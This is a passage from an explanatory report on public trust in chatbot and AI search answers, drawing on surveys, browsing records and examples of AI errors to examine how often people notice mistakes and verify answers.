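One participant in five in that survey suggested that LLMs should consistently cite their sources. Citations make answers easier to check, but they can also persuade people who don't check them. Ryser and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Trust typically fell when people looked up the references and found they were wrong. In other experiments, people also trusted fluent, well-organised answers more, whether or not they were accurate.

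People who use chatbots for news behave in much the same way. For *Action, Ease & Personalization*, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed weekly chatbot users in the US and India on behalf of the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI). CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that most interviewees took links as proof of accuracy, and few opened them every time. They typically judged the answer by the names of the linked websites. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

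This habit reflected a belief about how chatbots work. An Indian interviewee called them "nothing but a library". Others used words such as "reading" and "understanding", and often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to. But a chatbot can link to a reputable page that doesn't contain its claim, so the link is weaker evidence for the answer than it would be if this assumption were true.

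### Knowing about errors and spotting one

Well over half of the people CNTI interviewed said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot, but few could describe a particular case. The errors researchers saw them catch were about subjects they already followed. One person noticed that an American football schedule was last year's, and another that the articles about a fast-moving story were a month old. This is consistent with the finding that self-declared knowledge made no difference in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, because knowing this year's schedule helps much more in spotting a wrong one than feeling generally well informed about sport.

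Outdated answers may also be easier to notice than invented sources, because they often contain a date, whereas an invented source looks real until somebody searches for it. BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* reported in 2026 on a survey by the chatbot company ChatOn, in which 36% of users said they had encountered outdated information and 19% said they had encountered invented sources. Outdated information may also simply be more common.

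YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* found that about 11% of people who used AI daily to find facts said they had "never" seen it hallucinate. According to Workplace Journal's *Most Brits who use AI do not trust chatbots for work information* (2025), 33% of daily users saw hallucinations very or fairly often. Some of this difference may come from what people ask and what they count as a hallucination. But OpenAI reported major errors in one of every twenty gpt-5-thinking answers. Even at that rate, a person who asked one question a day would receive about 18 such answers in a year, so most of the people who answered "never" had probably missed some.

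Many people realise they might miss a chatbot's errors. In a poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell whether information from chatbots was true or false. They seem right to be unsure, but being unsure doesn't help them work out which answers to doubt.

Suppose a chatbot gives a woman 100 answers, 80 of them right, and she has time to check 20. If she picks those 20 at random, she will find about four of the wrong answers. If she instead checks the ones that seem most doubtful, and is as good a judge as the participants in the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, she will find about six. With a guide as good as the models' internal probabilities, she would find about nine. (The last two figures assume that her doubts about right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.)

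Learning that a fifth of the answers are wrong might make her doubt all 100 a little more, but she still would not know which 20 to check. If she knew that chatbots often give outdated rules and prices, and tend to invent obscure details such as the title of a dissertation, she could check those answers first.

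## Whether experience raises or lowers scepticism

People who use chatbots trust them more than non-users do. In one of the Reuters Institute's 2026 surveys, people who got news from chatbots were more than twice as likely as everyone else to trust it. Experience could explain the difference, but people inclined to trust chatbots could also be more likely to start using them and keep using them.

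There are four main explanations. Good experiences may build trust, because people who get useful answers come to expect more of them. Trusting people may be the first to adopt chatbots, in which case the gap existed before they had asked a single question. Users may rarely notice errors, and so think their chatbot does better than it does. Or sceptics may stop using chatbots, which leaves a more trusting group behind. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

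| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Good experiences build trust | The same person trusts chatbots more after using them for a while |
| Trusting people adopt first | Future users already trust chatbots more than other non-users do |
| Users rarely notice errors | People who can spot errors trust chatbots less than people who can't |
| Sceptics stop using chatbots | Former users trust chatbots less than current users do |

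More than one of these can be true. Good experiences are especially hard to separate from unnoticed errors, because a wrong answer seems like a good experience to a user who doesn't notice the mistake.

### Trust in AI summaries

Search engines show AI summaries to people who never asked for them. People who already trust AI are therefore unlikely to start using the summaries much earlier than others, and sceptics can't easily stop seeing them. If trust in the summaries rises, experience is a more likely cause than it would be for chatbots, which people choose to use.

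Trust in AI summaries rose slightly in the US. A Pew survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026 found that 58% of people who had seen AI summaries trusted the information in them at least to some degree, up from 53% in 2025, according to Plainspoke (2026), a daily digest of AI news. Over the same period, the share of adults who often saw summaries rose from 45% to 59%.

A change in who saw AI search summaries probably doesn't explain the increase in trust. In 2026, 76% of adults under 30 saw them often, compared with 33% of those aged 65 and over, so many of the people who saw their first summary that year were probably older. Older people trusted AI search answers slightly less in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, so including more of them should have lowered average trust.

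The five-point increase suggests that people become somewhat more trusting as they see more AI answers. But the summaries may also have improved, and people may have missed many of the remaining errors. The increase is also small for a year in which AI summaries became much more common.

### People who start and people who stop

Trust also affects who uses chatbots. Many of the American non-users Pew surveyed in February 2026 avoided chatbots partly because they distrusted the information, but it is less clear when their distrust began. Some may have been sceptical from the start, while others may have tried a chatbot and got poor answers.

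Many people stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) began with 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for conversations with artificial characters, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. The 63% of the original group who did not return may have been even more likely to stop. But the study concerned well-being, and people can tire of an artificial companion for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

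If other chatbots lose users at a similar rate, departures alone could make the remaining users look much more trusting. Suppose that 60 of a chatbot's 100 users trust its answers. Within a year 25 leave, 20 of whom didn't trust the answers. Of the 75 who remain, 55 trust the answers, so the share of users who do has risen from 60% to 73% although nobody has changed their mind.

### Trust can fall among users and non-users but rise overall

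New users can distort the averages too. In the following example, chatbot use rises from 33% to 49% of adults, as it did in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026. The trust figures are invented.

| | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use chatbots | 33% | 49% |
| Trust among users | 60% | 55% |
| Trust among non-users | 20% | 15% |
| Trust among all adults | 33.2% | 34.6% |

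The last row is an average of users and non-users, weighted by the size of each group:

- Earlier survey: (0.33 × 60%) + (0.67 × 20%) = 33.2%
- Later survey: (0.49 × 55%) + (0.51 × 15%) = 34.6%

Trust falls by five points among both users and non-users but rises among adults as a whole, because 16% of adults have moved from the less trusting group to the more trusting one. The gap between the groups is 40 points, so the move adds 0.16 × 40 = 6.4 points to the overall average, which more than offsets the five-point fall within each group.

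These figures fit two very different accounts of what happened to the new users, so they do not necessarily show that chatbots are disappointing their users.

Suppose first that using chatbots builds trust. At first, 20% of the new users trust chatbots, the same as other non-users. After some experience, 55% do. Everyone else becomes slightly more sceptical. Out of every 100 adults, 5.6 gain trust after becoming users and 4.2 other adults lose it.

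Suppose instead that non-users who trust chatbots are more likely to start using them. About 36% of the new users trusted chatbots before they started, a higher share than among the remaining non-users but a lower one than among existing users. Their move from one group to the other lowers trust among non-users from 20% to 15% and among users from 60% to about 52%, without anyone changing their mind. Only 1.4 in every 100 adults then need to gain trust to bring the users' figure up to 55%.

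Only a panel survey could distinguish these accounts, by checking what the new users had thought before they started.

### Studies that question the same people again

Such evidence is scarce. Pessianzadeh and colleagues note that few studies track how trust in generative AI changes in response to major model releases. The 2023 Dutch panel was not asked about the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Researchers have questioned people repeatedly in several more recent studies, but these are either small or mainly about something else.

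*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed 21, 36 and 23 people in three successive waves and found that ratings of AI's reliability clearly rose. This fits the idea that good experiences build trust. But at least 15 people in the second wave had not taken part in the first, and in groups this small, a few newcomers who liked AI could have produced much of the increase.

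*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) questioned the same 60 people before and after they used a chatbot. Their average trust score rose from 3.57 to 3.85, a statistically significant difference, and the researchers conclude that using the chatbot increased trust. However, the first score measured trust in automation generally, while the second measured trust in the chatbot they had just used. Someone who distrusts self-driving cars could give a chatbot a higher score without having learned anything from using it. The experiment also can't show whether the higher score would have lasted through a month of ordinary use.

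Longer experiments have mostly addressed other questions. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked changes in how people who already had AI companions perceived a different chatbot over four weeks of use. *Tailored to you* (2026) randomly assigned people to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had received personal information about them in advance, or one that started afresh each time. One aim was to test whether memory makes people more likely to accept incorrect information. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it can't show how using one compares with not using one.

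To find out whether good experiences make people trust chatbots or trusting people just adopt them earlier, researchers would need to ask non-users how accurate they think chatbots are, wait for some of them to start using chatbots, and then ask everyone again. They would also need to keep surveying people who stopped using chatbots.

### News users who notice errors

In Pew's August 2026 survey, 57% of Americans who ever got news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). About 35% of adults ever got news this way, so roughly one adult in five both used chatbots for news and noticed what looked like errors.

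Despite these errors, the share of adults who got news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% in 2025 to 15% in 2026. Pew asked about errors only among people who still got news from chatbots, so it may have missed some who had stopped because of mistakes. But it included the 20% of adults who got news this way "rarely", so people who had only cut down would still have been counted.

Pew did not check whether the information was inaccurate. People who follow politics closely may call a correct answer wrong because it contradicts their views. Only 29% of chatbot news users found it easy to tell what was true, while 36% found it difficult and the rest weren't sure, according to Plainspoke. These users therefore notice some errors, but most can't be confident that they notice them all.

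### Programmers, who can see many of the errors

Programmers can check AI answers more easily than most people, because code that doesn't work often fails when they run it. If users trust chatbots only because they miss the errors, programmers should trust them less than other users do.

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has asked about AI in its yearly survey since 2023. Its *Hype or not?* (2023) gives the first year's results, and its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) gives the second year's. The figures on use come from *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and those for the latest year from *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), both also by Stack Overflow.

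| Share of respondents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | No comparable figure |
| Viewed AI tools favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trusted the accuracy of the output | 42% | 43% | 29–33% | Question changed |
| Distrusted it | No full figure | 31% | 46% | Question changed |

The 2025 figure is a range because published figures differ. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives 33%, while Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%. By either figure, trust fell by about ten points or more in a year when use rose by 17.

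One possible reason is that programmers saw more errors even though the tools were improving. Suppose a programmer asks an AI tool 10 questions a week and gets 2 wrong answers. A year later, the error rate has halved, but the programmer now asks 50 questions a week and gets 5 wrong answers. People who judge a tool by the number of errors they remember could trust it less even though it had become more accurate. Programmers may also have started giving AI harder tasks. In 2025, 45% complained about solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code.

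#### How much of the fall is real

Part of the fall may come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the question about trust, which is close to the number who used AI tools, so the question seems to have gone mainly to users. It is unclear whether this was also true in 2025. If everyone answered that year, non-users would have made up about 21% of the answers. If only 5% of non-users trusted AI, an overall figure of 33% would mean that about 40% of users trusted it, only three points fewer than in 2024.

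The growth in distrust is harder to explain this way. If 80% of non-users distrusted AI in 2025, the published figure of 46% means that about 37% of users did too. That would still be a rise of six points from 2024, but much less than the 15 points Stack Overflow announced in *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also warns that the respondents chose to take part and may not be representative of programmers. Waters's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) adds that Stack Overflow recruited them mainly through its own channels, which reach its most committed users. The number of responses fell from about 65,000 in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. Programmers who are happy with AI answers have less reason to visit Stack Overflow, so the survey's respondents could increasingly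 be sceptics. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes its human-written answers as a check on AI.

However, the share of respondents with a favourable view of AI stopped falling in 2026, which would be surprising if satisfied programmers were steadily leaving the survey. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users had a favourable view, compared with 62% of all respondents. Daily users can see many of AI's errors but may find it useful anyway, and people who never liked it may not have become daily users.

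Differences in skill provide some support for the idea that people keep trusting AI tools when they don't notice the errors. In 2024, 49% of people learning to code trusted the accuracy of AI tools, compared with 42% of professionals, who are presumably better at spotting bad code. The Decoder reports that 20% of veteran developers highly distrusted AI in 2025. But learners ask easier questions, which AI tools probably answer more accurately, so their greater trust may be partly justified. The share of learners who trusted the tools' accuracy fell to 37% in 2025.

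Comparing Stack Overflow's 2026 results with the previous year's is misleading because the question had changed. More than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output in 2026, compared with 31% the year before. In 2024, respondents rated their trust on a scale from high trust to high distrust, with a neutral midpoint. In 2026, Stack Overflow asked when they trusted AI, and one possible answer was "for low-risk work tasks only". Someone who chose that answer would have counted as trusting AI, but could easily have chosen "somewhat distrust" on the old scale.

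### How people react to an error

Psychologists had studied distrust of computers long before ChatGPT. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) use "algorithm aversion" to mean a preference for human decision-makers over algorithms, which people have shown for decades. Some researchers use it more narrowly, to mean people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still makes fewer mistakes than a human.

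Experienced chatbot users do not usually seem to become more sceptical than beginners, as they would if a single obvious error could outweigh dozens of good answers. Only a minority of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed said that hallucinations had greatly reduced their trust. The use of chatbots for news has also grown, although most of these users report errors.

Chatbots differ from the algorithms in that older research in ways that could make people react less strongly to errors. A forecasting program gives one prediction, which later proves right or wrong, whereas a chatbot user can point out an error and often get a better answer within seconds. The alternative to a chatbot is also often a longer search through web pages rather than a human expert, so people may tolerate errors to save time.

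People may follow a chatbot's instructions even when they think the instructions are wrong. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) had people set up computer security with a chatbot's help. The participants believed the study was about how easy the chatbot was to use. They rated whether its instructions were clear, helpful and trustworthy, and the researchers could compare these ratings with what the participants did. The remark in the title expresses both doubt and reliance. The speaker would count as a sceptic in a poll, but the chatbot's error would have had the same effect if the speaker had believed it.

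Participants in a study may follow a chatbot's instructions when they wouldn't at home, because they assume that the researchers want them to or that nothing bad can happen. For a stronger test, researchers could show a clear chatbot error to a randomly chosen half of a group, then compare both halves' trust and reliance some weeks later. This would show whether people remember the error or soon return to their old habits.

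### Knowing more about AI

Experience might also change trust by teaching people about AI. In four surveys by Tully and colleagues, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a large European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

The researchers then ran seven studies and found the opposite. Most of the studies measured people's knowledge of AI with tests of 17 or 25 questions rather than relying on their own estimates. Students who scored lower were more willing to use AI for their assignments, and in another study people with lower scores reported using AI more over the previous six months. National figures from 27 countries showed the same pattern.

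Tully and colleagues attribute this to the sense of magic that AI can create. One of their examples is an AI that predicts how funny people will find a joke. Someone who knows little about AI may think this requires a sense of humour and be amazed that a machine has one. Someone who knows that an AI can find patterns in earlier jokes and ratings is less impressed and less eager to use it.

This finding is more about enthusiasm for using AI than trust in its accuracy. People who knew more about AI were less eager to use it, even though they generally thought it was more capable and more ethical, and feared it less. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculations, which the more knowledgeable people were keener to give to AI. Looking up a tax deadline is probably one of these tasks, so the results do not imply that people who know little about AI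 are the most likely to believe a chatbot's factual claims.

The heaviest AI users scored lower on the tests, which suggests that using AI often is a poor way to learn how it works. In the Searchlight poll, regular chatbot users also knew no more than other people about how a chatbot produces its answers.

A Chinese survey seems to contradict Tully and colleagues. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 934 adults in December 2025. People with more trust in generative AI used it more often and for more purposes, and rated their own knowledge of AI much higher. After adjusting for age, education and several other differences, someone one standard deviation above average in trust was about 0.3 standard deviations above average in frequency of use and 0.7 in self-rated knowledge.

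Both results can be right, because Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge while Lai and colleagues asked people to rate their own. Someone who has had only good experiences with a chatbot may feel like an expert and trust its answers without being able to explain how it works. Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements whatever their content, which would raise their scores on both trust and self-rated knowledge.

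The Chinese scale also measures something much broader than belief in accuracy. It has ten statements, which fall into three groups:

- Three concern performance, including whether AI tools are consistent and meet the user's needs.
- Four concern relationships, including whether AI tools care about the user's well-being.
- Three begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if", and continue with conditions such as the AI providing its sources.

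Each group of statements counts for a third of the trust score. Someone who distrusts AI completely could still raise their score by strongly agreeing that it should provide sources. When the researchers analysed the three groups together, people who scored higher on the statements about conditions used AI less often, so these statements seem to measure caution as well as trust.

The survey was carried out only once, so it can't show whether use or trust came first. Its respondents were also young (29 on average) and well educated (two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree). In a separate analysis, Lai and colleagues examined about 150,000 posts on the Chinese social network Weibo from January 2023 to August 2024, a period that included the first wave of Chinese chatbots. They found no systematic change in attitudes to AI's effects on society.

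### Trust that depends on the task

Experience may teach people when to trust a chatbot instead of making them more or less trusting in general. Average trust could then stay flat while people's judgement improved, because they would trust some answers more and others less.

Stack Overflow's 2026 question is useful here, even though it broke the earlier series. Out of 14,304 respondents:

| How programmers trust AI output at work | Share |
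|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

About four in five respondents put some condition on their trust. Their reported use of AI was also selective. Of those who developed software with AI, 67% mainly used it to write code in areas they already knew, while 20% mainly used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Programmers can recognise bad code in areas they know, and errors do little harm in code that nobody is using yet.

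Still, the most popular answer is ambiguous. A programmer who verifies every line doesn't need to trust the AI, and might have chosen "distrust" on the old scale while being just as willing to use it. The 48% may reflect how easy code is to test more than confidence in AI.

Lai and colleagues found similar distinctions in interviews with 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school. One participant worried little about facts in AI-written stories but was much more sceptical of AI-written news. Another used AI drafts for unimportant work and checked specialised answers against academic sources. People who described themselves as broadly trusting also checked or limited their use of AI when mistakes would matter more.

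A large British survey, however, suggests that experience does not teach people to distinguish sharply between topics. Nearly everyone in the sample Enock and Margetts studied had used an LLM, but their trust hardly varied from topic to topic. The survey covered only serious topics, such as health and elections, and did not ask about recipes or film plots. People may trust a chatbot's medical and legal answers equally but still treat its stories differently.

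It is also unclear whether people learn this selective trust from using chatbots, since a student doesn't need experience of AI to know that a mistake in a news report matters more than one in a fairy tale. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* found that people's views of AI's reliability, data safety and ethics became more distinct over time, but its groups were too small and changed too much to settle the question. Comparing new and long-term users of the same chatbot would be more informative, as long as researchers also tracked down people who had quit.

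Even if people do become more selective, they may base their caution on how harmful an error would be, not on how likely it is. In the spring 2026 study of Google's AI summaries, cited pages supported the claims most often on health topics. Someone who doubted only the health summaries would be sceptical where unsupported claims were rarest. That could still be sensible, because a wrong dose can do far more damage than a wrong film title, but they would miss many of the more common errors.

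## How often people check chatbot answers

People who say they trust an answer only when they can verify it may still leave most answers unchecked. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, between a quarter and about two-fifths of users said they regularly checked answers or opened the linked pages. Browsing records show much less clicking than these survey answers suggest. But people can check an answer without clicking a link, and many clicks are for purposes other than checking.

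### What people say they do

In April 2026, the security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the US and the UK, more than 1,000 of whom used chatbots. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about 30% of the users regularly checked the answers. The rest split almost evenly between those who sometimes checked and those who rarely or never did. Yet about nine in ten said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility.

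These figures are weaker evidence than those from independent pollsters, because F-Secure sells protection against online risks and benefits if people seem careless. F-Secure also describes its main question in two ways, once as about chatbot answers in general and once as about answers that "sound confident", which people may check less often. And although 70% of users said they checked sometimes at most, only 31% said they had ever relied on an answer without checking it. Many of the 70% must have used an unchecked answer at some point, but they may not have thought of trivial questions as "relying" on a chatbot.

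For its *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, the Reuters Institute asked people in six countries who had seen an AI answer in their search results in the past week how often they "click through to the source of the information". 33% said always or often, 37% sometimes and 28% rarely or never. The youngest adults were the most likely to say they clicked regularly, at 39%, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over.

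In another Reuters Institute survey, 42% of people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the original source (*Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report*, 2026). In a British study by the pollster Ipsos, only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links (Reeves, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, 2026). The study was part of a project by the AOP, an association of online publishers, whose members lose visitors when people don't click.

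| Survey | Who answered | What they said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues, winter 2024–25 | LLM users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | Always verify what an LLM tells them | 38% |
| Reuters Institute, mid-2025 | People who had seen AI search answers | Always or often click through to the source | 33% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | People who used chatbots for news | Always or often click through to the source | 42% |
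| F-Secure, April 2026 | Chatbot users in the US and the UK | Regularly check answers | 30% |
| Reeves, July 2026 | ChatGPT users in the UK | Click through to links | About 25% |

The surveys in this table can't show whether people check chatbot answers more or less than they used to. The share who click was 33% in the Reuters Institute's earlier result and 42% in its later one, but the two results describe different groups, and people who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in it. The institute classed 38% of them as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. The other surveys differ even more in their questions and samples.

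### What browsing records show

The best records of behaviour come from 900 American adults who agreed to install an app that tracked their browsing. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses every web address they visited on a tracked device in March 2025. The records showed what each person searched for and where they went next, but not what Google had displayed, so Pew repeated the searches in April and recorded the results, including any AI summary and up to three of its links.

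Of 68,879 different searches, 18% produced a summary. Pew then compared what people did after visiting the two kinds of results page:

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries probably reduced clicking, but the comparison can't show by how much, because they appeared more often for some kinds of search than for others. About 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why" produced a summary, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "facebook" usually wants to visit Facebook and will click its link, while a person who asks how many ounces are in a pound may leave without clicking, whether or not the page has a summary.

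These results are hard to reconcile with people's own reports. If "often" means at least half the time, and the 33% who told the Reuters Institute that they always or often clicked see as many summaries as everyone else, they alone would open a source for at least one in six of all summaries. Pew recorded a click on a source for about one in a hundred, or 9% if clicks on ordinary results also count.

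The Reuters Institute considered its figures broadly in line with such tracking data. Both suggest that most people usually don't click, but they differ widely on how often people do. Respondents may remember the searches that mattered to them and forget dozens of trivial ones, or they may want to seem careful. Some of the gap could also come from differences between countries, and from Pew recording only the first three links in a summary.

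People can check a summary without clicking its links, and those who click may only want to read more, so the 1% is not the share of summaries that people checked. Someone who doubts a summary can search again with different words, which Pew counted as continuing to search. They can also compare the summary with what they already know or ask a colleague, and neither would appear in the records. In F-Secure's survey, 77% of users who checked answers searched online and 54% relied on their own knowledge, so counting clicks on a chatbot's links would miss most of what they considered checking.

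Pew returned to the subject in August 2026 with a survey instead of browsing records. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, suggests that AI search summaries may have become more common since 2025, people may notice them more, or both. Either way, people may have changed how they use the summaries since Pew tracked their browsing.

Later traffic figures suggest that people didn't start clicking more. Data from the analytics company Chartbeat, cited by the Reuters Institute, show that visits from Google searches to more than 2,500 websites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. AI summaries are one likely cause, but people may also have moved some searches to chatbots, and Google may have ranked the sites differently.

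### Clicks on news sources

Pew tracked Google searches, so its results may not apply to people who open a chatbot to ask about the news. The main evidence about those people is the Reuters Institute's finding that 42% of them always or often clicked through. The share ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. It was 44% among people who got news from search engines and 36% among those who got it from social media.

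The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives a much lower figure, contrasting the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news with the "only 4 percent" who regularly click through. But the Reuters Institute calculated the 4% as a share of all respondents in 27 countries and regions, and only 9% of those respondents used chatbots for news. Four out of nine is about 44%, which is consistent with the institute's 42% given rounding. So people who get news from chatbots say they click through about as often as people who get it from search engines.

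Chatbot users click through for somewhat different reasons than search and social media users. Among those who clicked through, 51% of chatbot users wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. According to The Decoder, 44% of the chatbot users clicked to verify the news and 43% to check its source. The Decoder calls them "far more likely" to do this than search or social media users, but the Reuters Institute describes the differences as quite small, at nine percentage points or less.

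If regular clickers gave the same reasons as everyone else who clicked, only about 18% of chatbot news users (44% of the 42% who clicked regularly) clicked regularly and did so to verify. Chatbot news users follow the news closely and use many sources, so they should be better than most people at checking. If they overstate how often they click as much as users of AI summaries seem to, the true share is lower.

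Some people instead use chatbots to check the news. About a third of those who used chatbots for news asked them to assess how reliable a news source was. Many more people use search engines to check the news. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans at least sometimes get news through search engines, and that finding out whether a story is true is a common reason.

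A search is a weaker check than it used to be, however, because the results page may begin with an AI summary. Someone who looks up a chatbot's claim and reads only the summary is comparing one LLM's answer with another's. Both may rely on the same web page, as could easily have happened with the question about Indian sailors in Stanford's test. In F-Secure's survey, 35% of users said they had used AI to fact-check AI. The problem is smaller for breaking news, because Google mostly doesn't show summaries for those searches.

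### What conversation records can and can't show

News is only a small part of what people ask chatbots about. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of those who had used AI to find information in the past week had used it for news. Researching a topic was the most common task. Researchers have studied chatbot conversations directly to see the full range of questions.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study by the company's economists and Harvard's David Deming, based on 1.5 million conversations. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, the study covers only consumer accounts, no human read the messages, and a representative sample included about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of use within a year. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports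 that the largest category was practical guidance, such as personalised advice and ideas, at around 29%. Tutoring alone made up about 10% of all messages.

Personal use also grew much faster than use for work. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, about half of messages were unrelated to work in June 2024, and roughly 73% were by July 2025. Over that period, non-work messages multiplied by about eight and work messages by more than three, which implies that total use grew at least 5.5 times. The share of messages seeking information also rose, so their number must have grown roughly ninefold.

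New users sent many of those messages. But anyone who asks a chatbot more questions must either spend more time checking or check a smaller share of the answers. The growth in questions seems to have continued, since the Reuters Institute's surveys show another large rise in factual questions between 2025 and 2026. *What ChatGPT Users Want* notes that other companies have published similar research, including Anthropic, whose Economic Index covers consumer and business use.

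None of these records can show how often people check answers. Suppose two people ask ChatGPT when a museum closes. One goes straight there, while the other looks at the museum's website first and finds that the answer was wrong. If neither writes to ChatGPT again, their conversations look identical. The records also can't show that the first person went to the museum, so they don't measure reliance.

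Follow-up questions can also mislead researchers, because they can look like verification without giving the user any independent evidence. The record would have looked this way when the lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether an invented court case was real. In F-Secure's survey, about one in five people who checked answers did so by asking the same chatbot again. Asking again can expose an inconsistent answer, but the chatbot can also repeat its mistake.

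### Why people who doubt chatbots may not check

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The institute suggests that people may use links mainly to learn more about something they already believe, or that regular clickers may come to trust the answers because the sources support them. Possibly, people who distrust the answers also ignore them instead of checking them.

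People who do read the answer can find checking it difficult as well as slow. In F-Secure's survey, 37.5% of users said they lacked a reliable source to check against, the most common obstacle. Another 19% said that checking took too long, and 15% didn't know how to do it. Much of the practical guidance people ask for has no obvious source to check, unlike a fact such as an opening time. A student learning algebra from ChatGPT, for example, would have to find another explanation and understand it well enough to compare the two.

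Others don't check because the answer already looks good enough. In the same survey, 34% gave this reason, and 47% said they didn't question a response further if it "sounds right". The Reuters Institute found similar attitudes and compares them to "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough instead of searching for the best. Speed and ease are among the main reasons people use chatbots, and checking answers carefully gives up much of that advantage.

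But a wrong answer can sound right. The researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops and environmental change. Claude wrote that poetry boosts memory by 27%, although the study had not looked at memory. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Illingworth writes that he caught the error only because the paper was his own, and that a precise figure makes a sentence "feel checked". Even a reader who knew that chatbots invent things would have had no particular reason to doubt the claim about memory.

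Habit may also play a part. Among people who told F-Secure they used chatbots for many kinds of task, 41% rarely or never checked the answers, compared with 26% of those who used them only for certain or simple tasks. The company suggests that people who use a chatbot for everything may form one general impression of it instead of judging it separately on each subject. It acknowledges that the cause could run the other way, since people who rarely check may feel comfortable using chatbots more widely.

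### When not checking is reasonable

Many of these people may be right not to check. If a chatbot is usually accurate and a mistake would cost little, verifying every answer wastes more time than it saves. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *H* is the harm from acting on it and *c* is the cost of checking.

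Illingworth now asks for the original source of every fact and says this takes about two minutes. That is $0.50 of time for someone who values theirs at $15 an hour. Suppose 5% of answers contain a serious error and a check would reveal 80% of those errors. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error would cost more than 0.50 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = $12.50. Few people would lose that much by getting a film's release date wrong in conversation. But if a wrong tax deadline would lead to a $100 fine, a check saves an average of $4 for $0.50 of time.

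The threshold depends heavily on how accurate the chatbot is. The first two error rates below are close to those OpenAI reported for major errors in answers from GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking, and the third is hypothetical:

| Chance of a serious error | Harm above which a check is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 20% | $3.13 |
| 5% | $12.50 |
| 1% | $62.50 |

As chatbots improve, people can sensibly check their answers less often. A fall in checking or a rise in trust would not by itself show that users had become careless or gullible.

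This argument works only if people have a reasonable idea of the risk. An average error rate can be badly wrong for a particular question, and people who have missed earlier errors will tend to underestimate the risk. They may also misjudge how useful a check is. If asking the same chatbot again would reveal only 10% of its errors, the threshold at a 5% error rate rises from $12.50 to $100, so even a quick check may not be worth doing if it misses most errors.

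Some of the harm from an unchecked answer may also fall on other people. In F-Secure's survey, 21% of users said they had shared something from a chatbot before verifying it. A teacher who repeats the invented finding about poetry and memory teaches a whole class something false, but might lose nothing by it and so have little reason to spend two minutes checking. According to OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, about 600 million of which were requests for information. If only 1% of the replies to those requests were wrong, ChatGPT would be giving six million wrong answers a day.

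## Health questions: trust and reliance, 2023 to 2026

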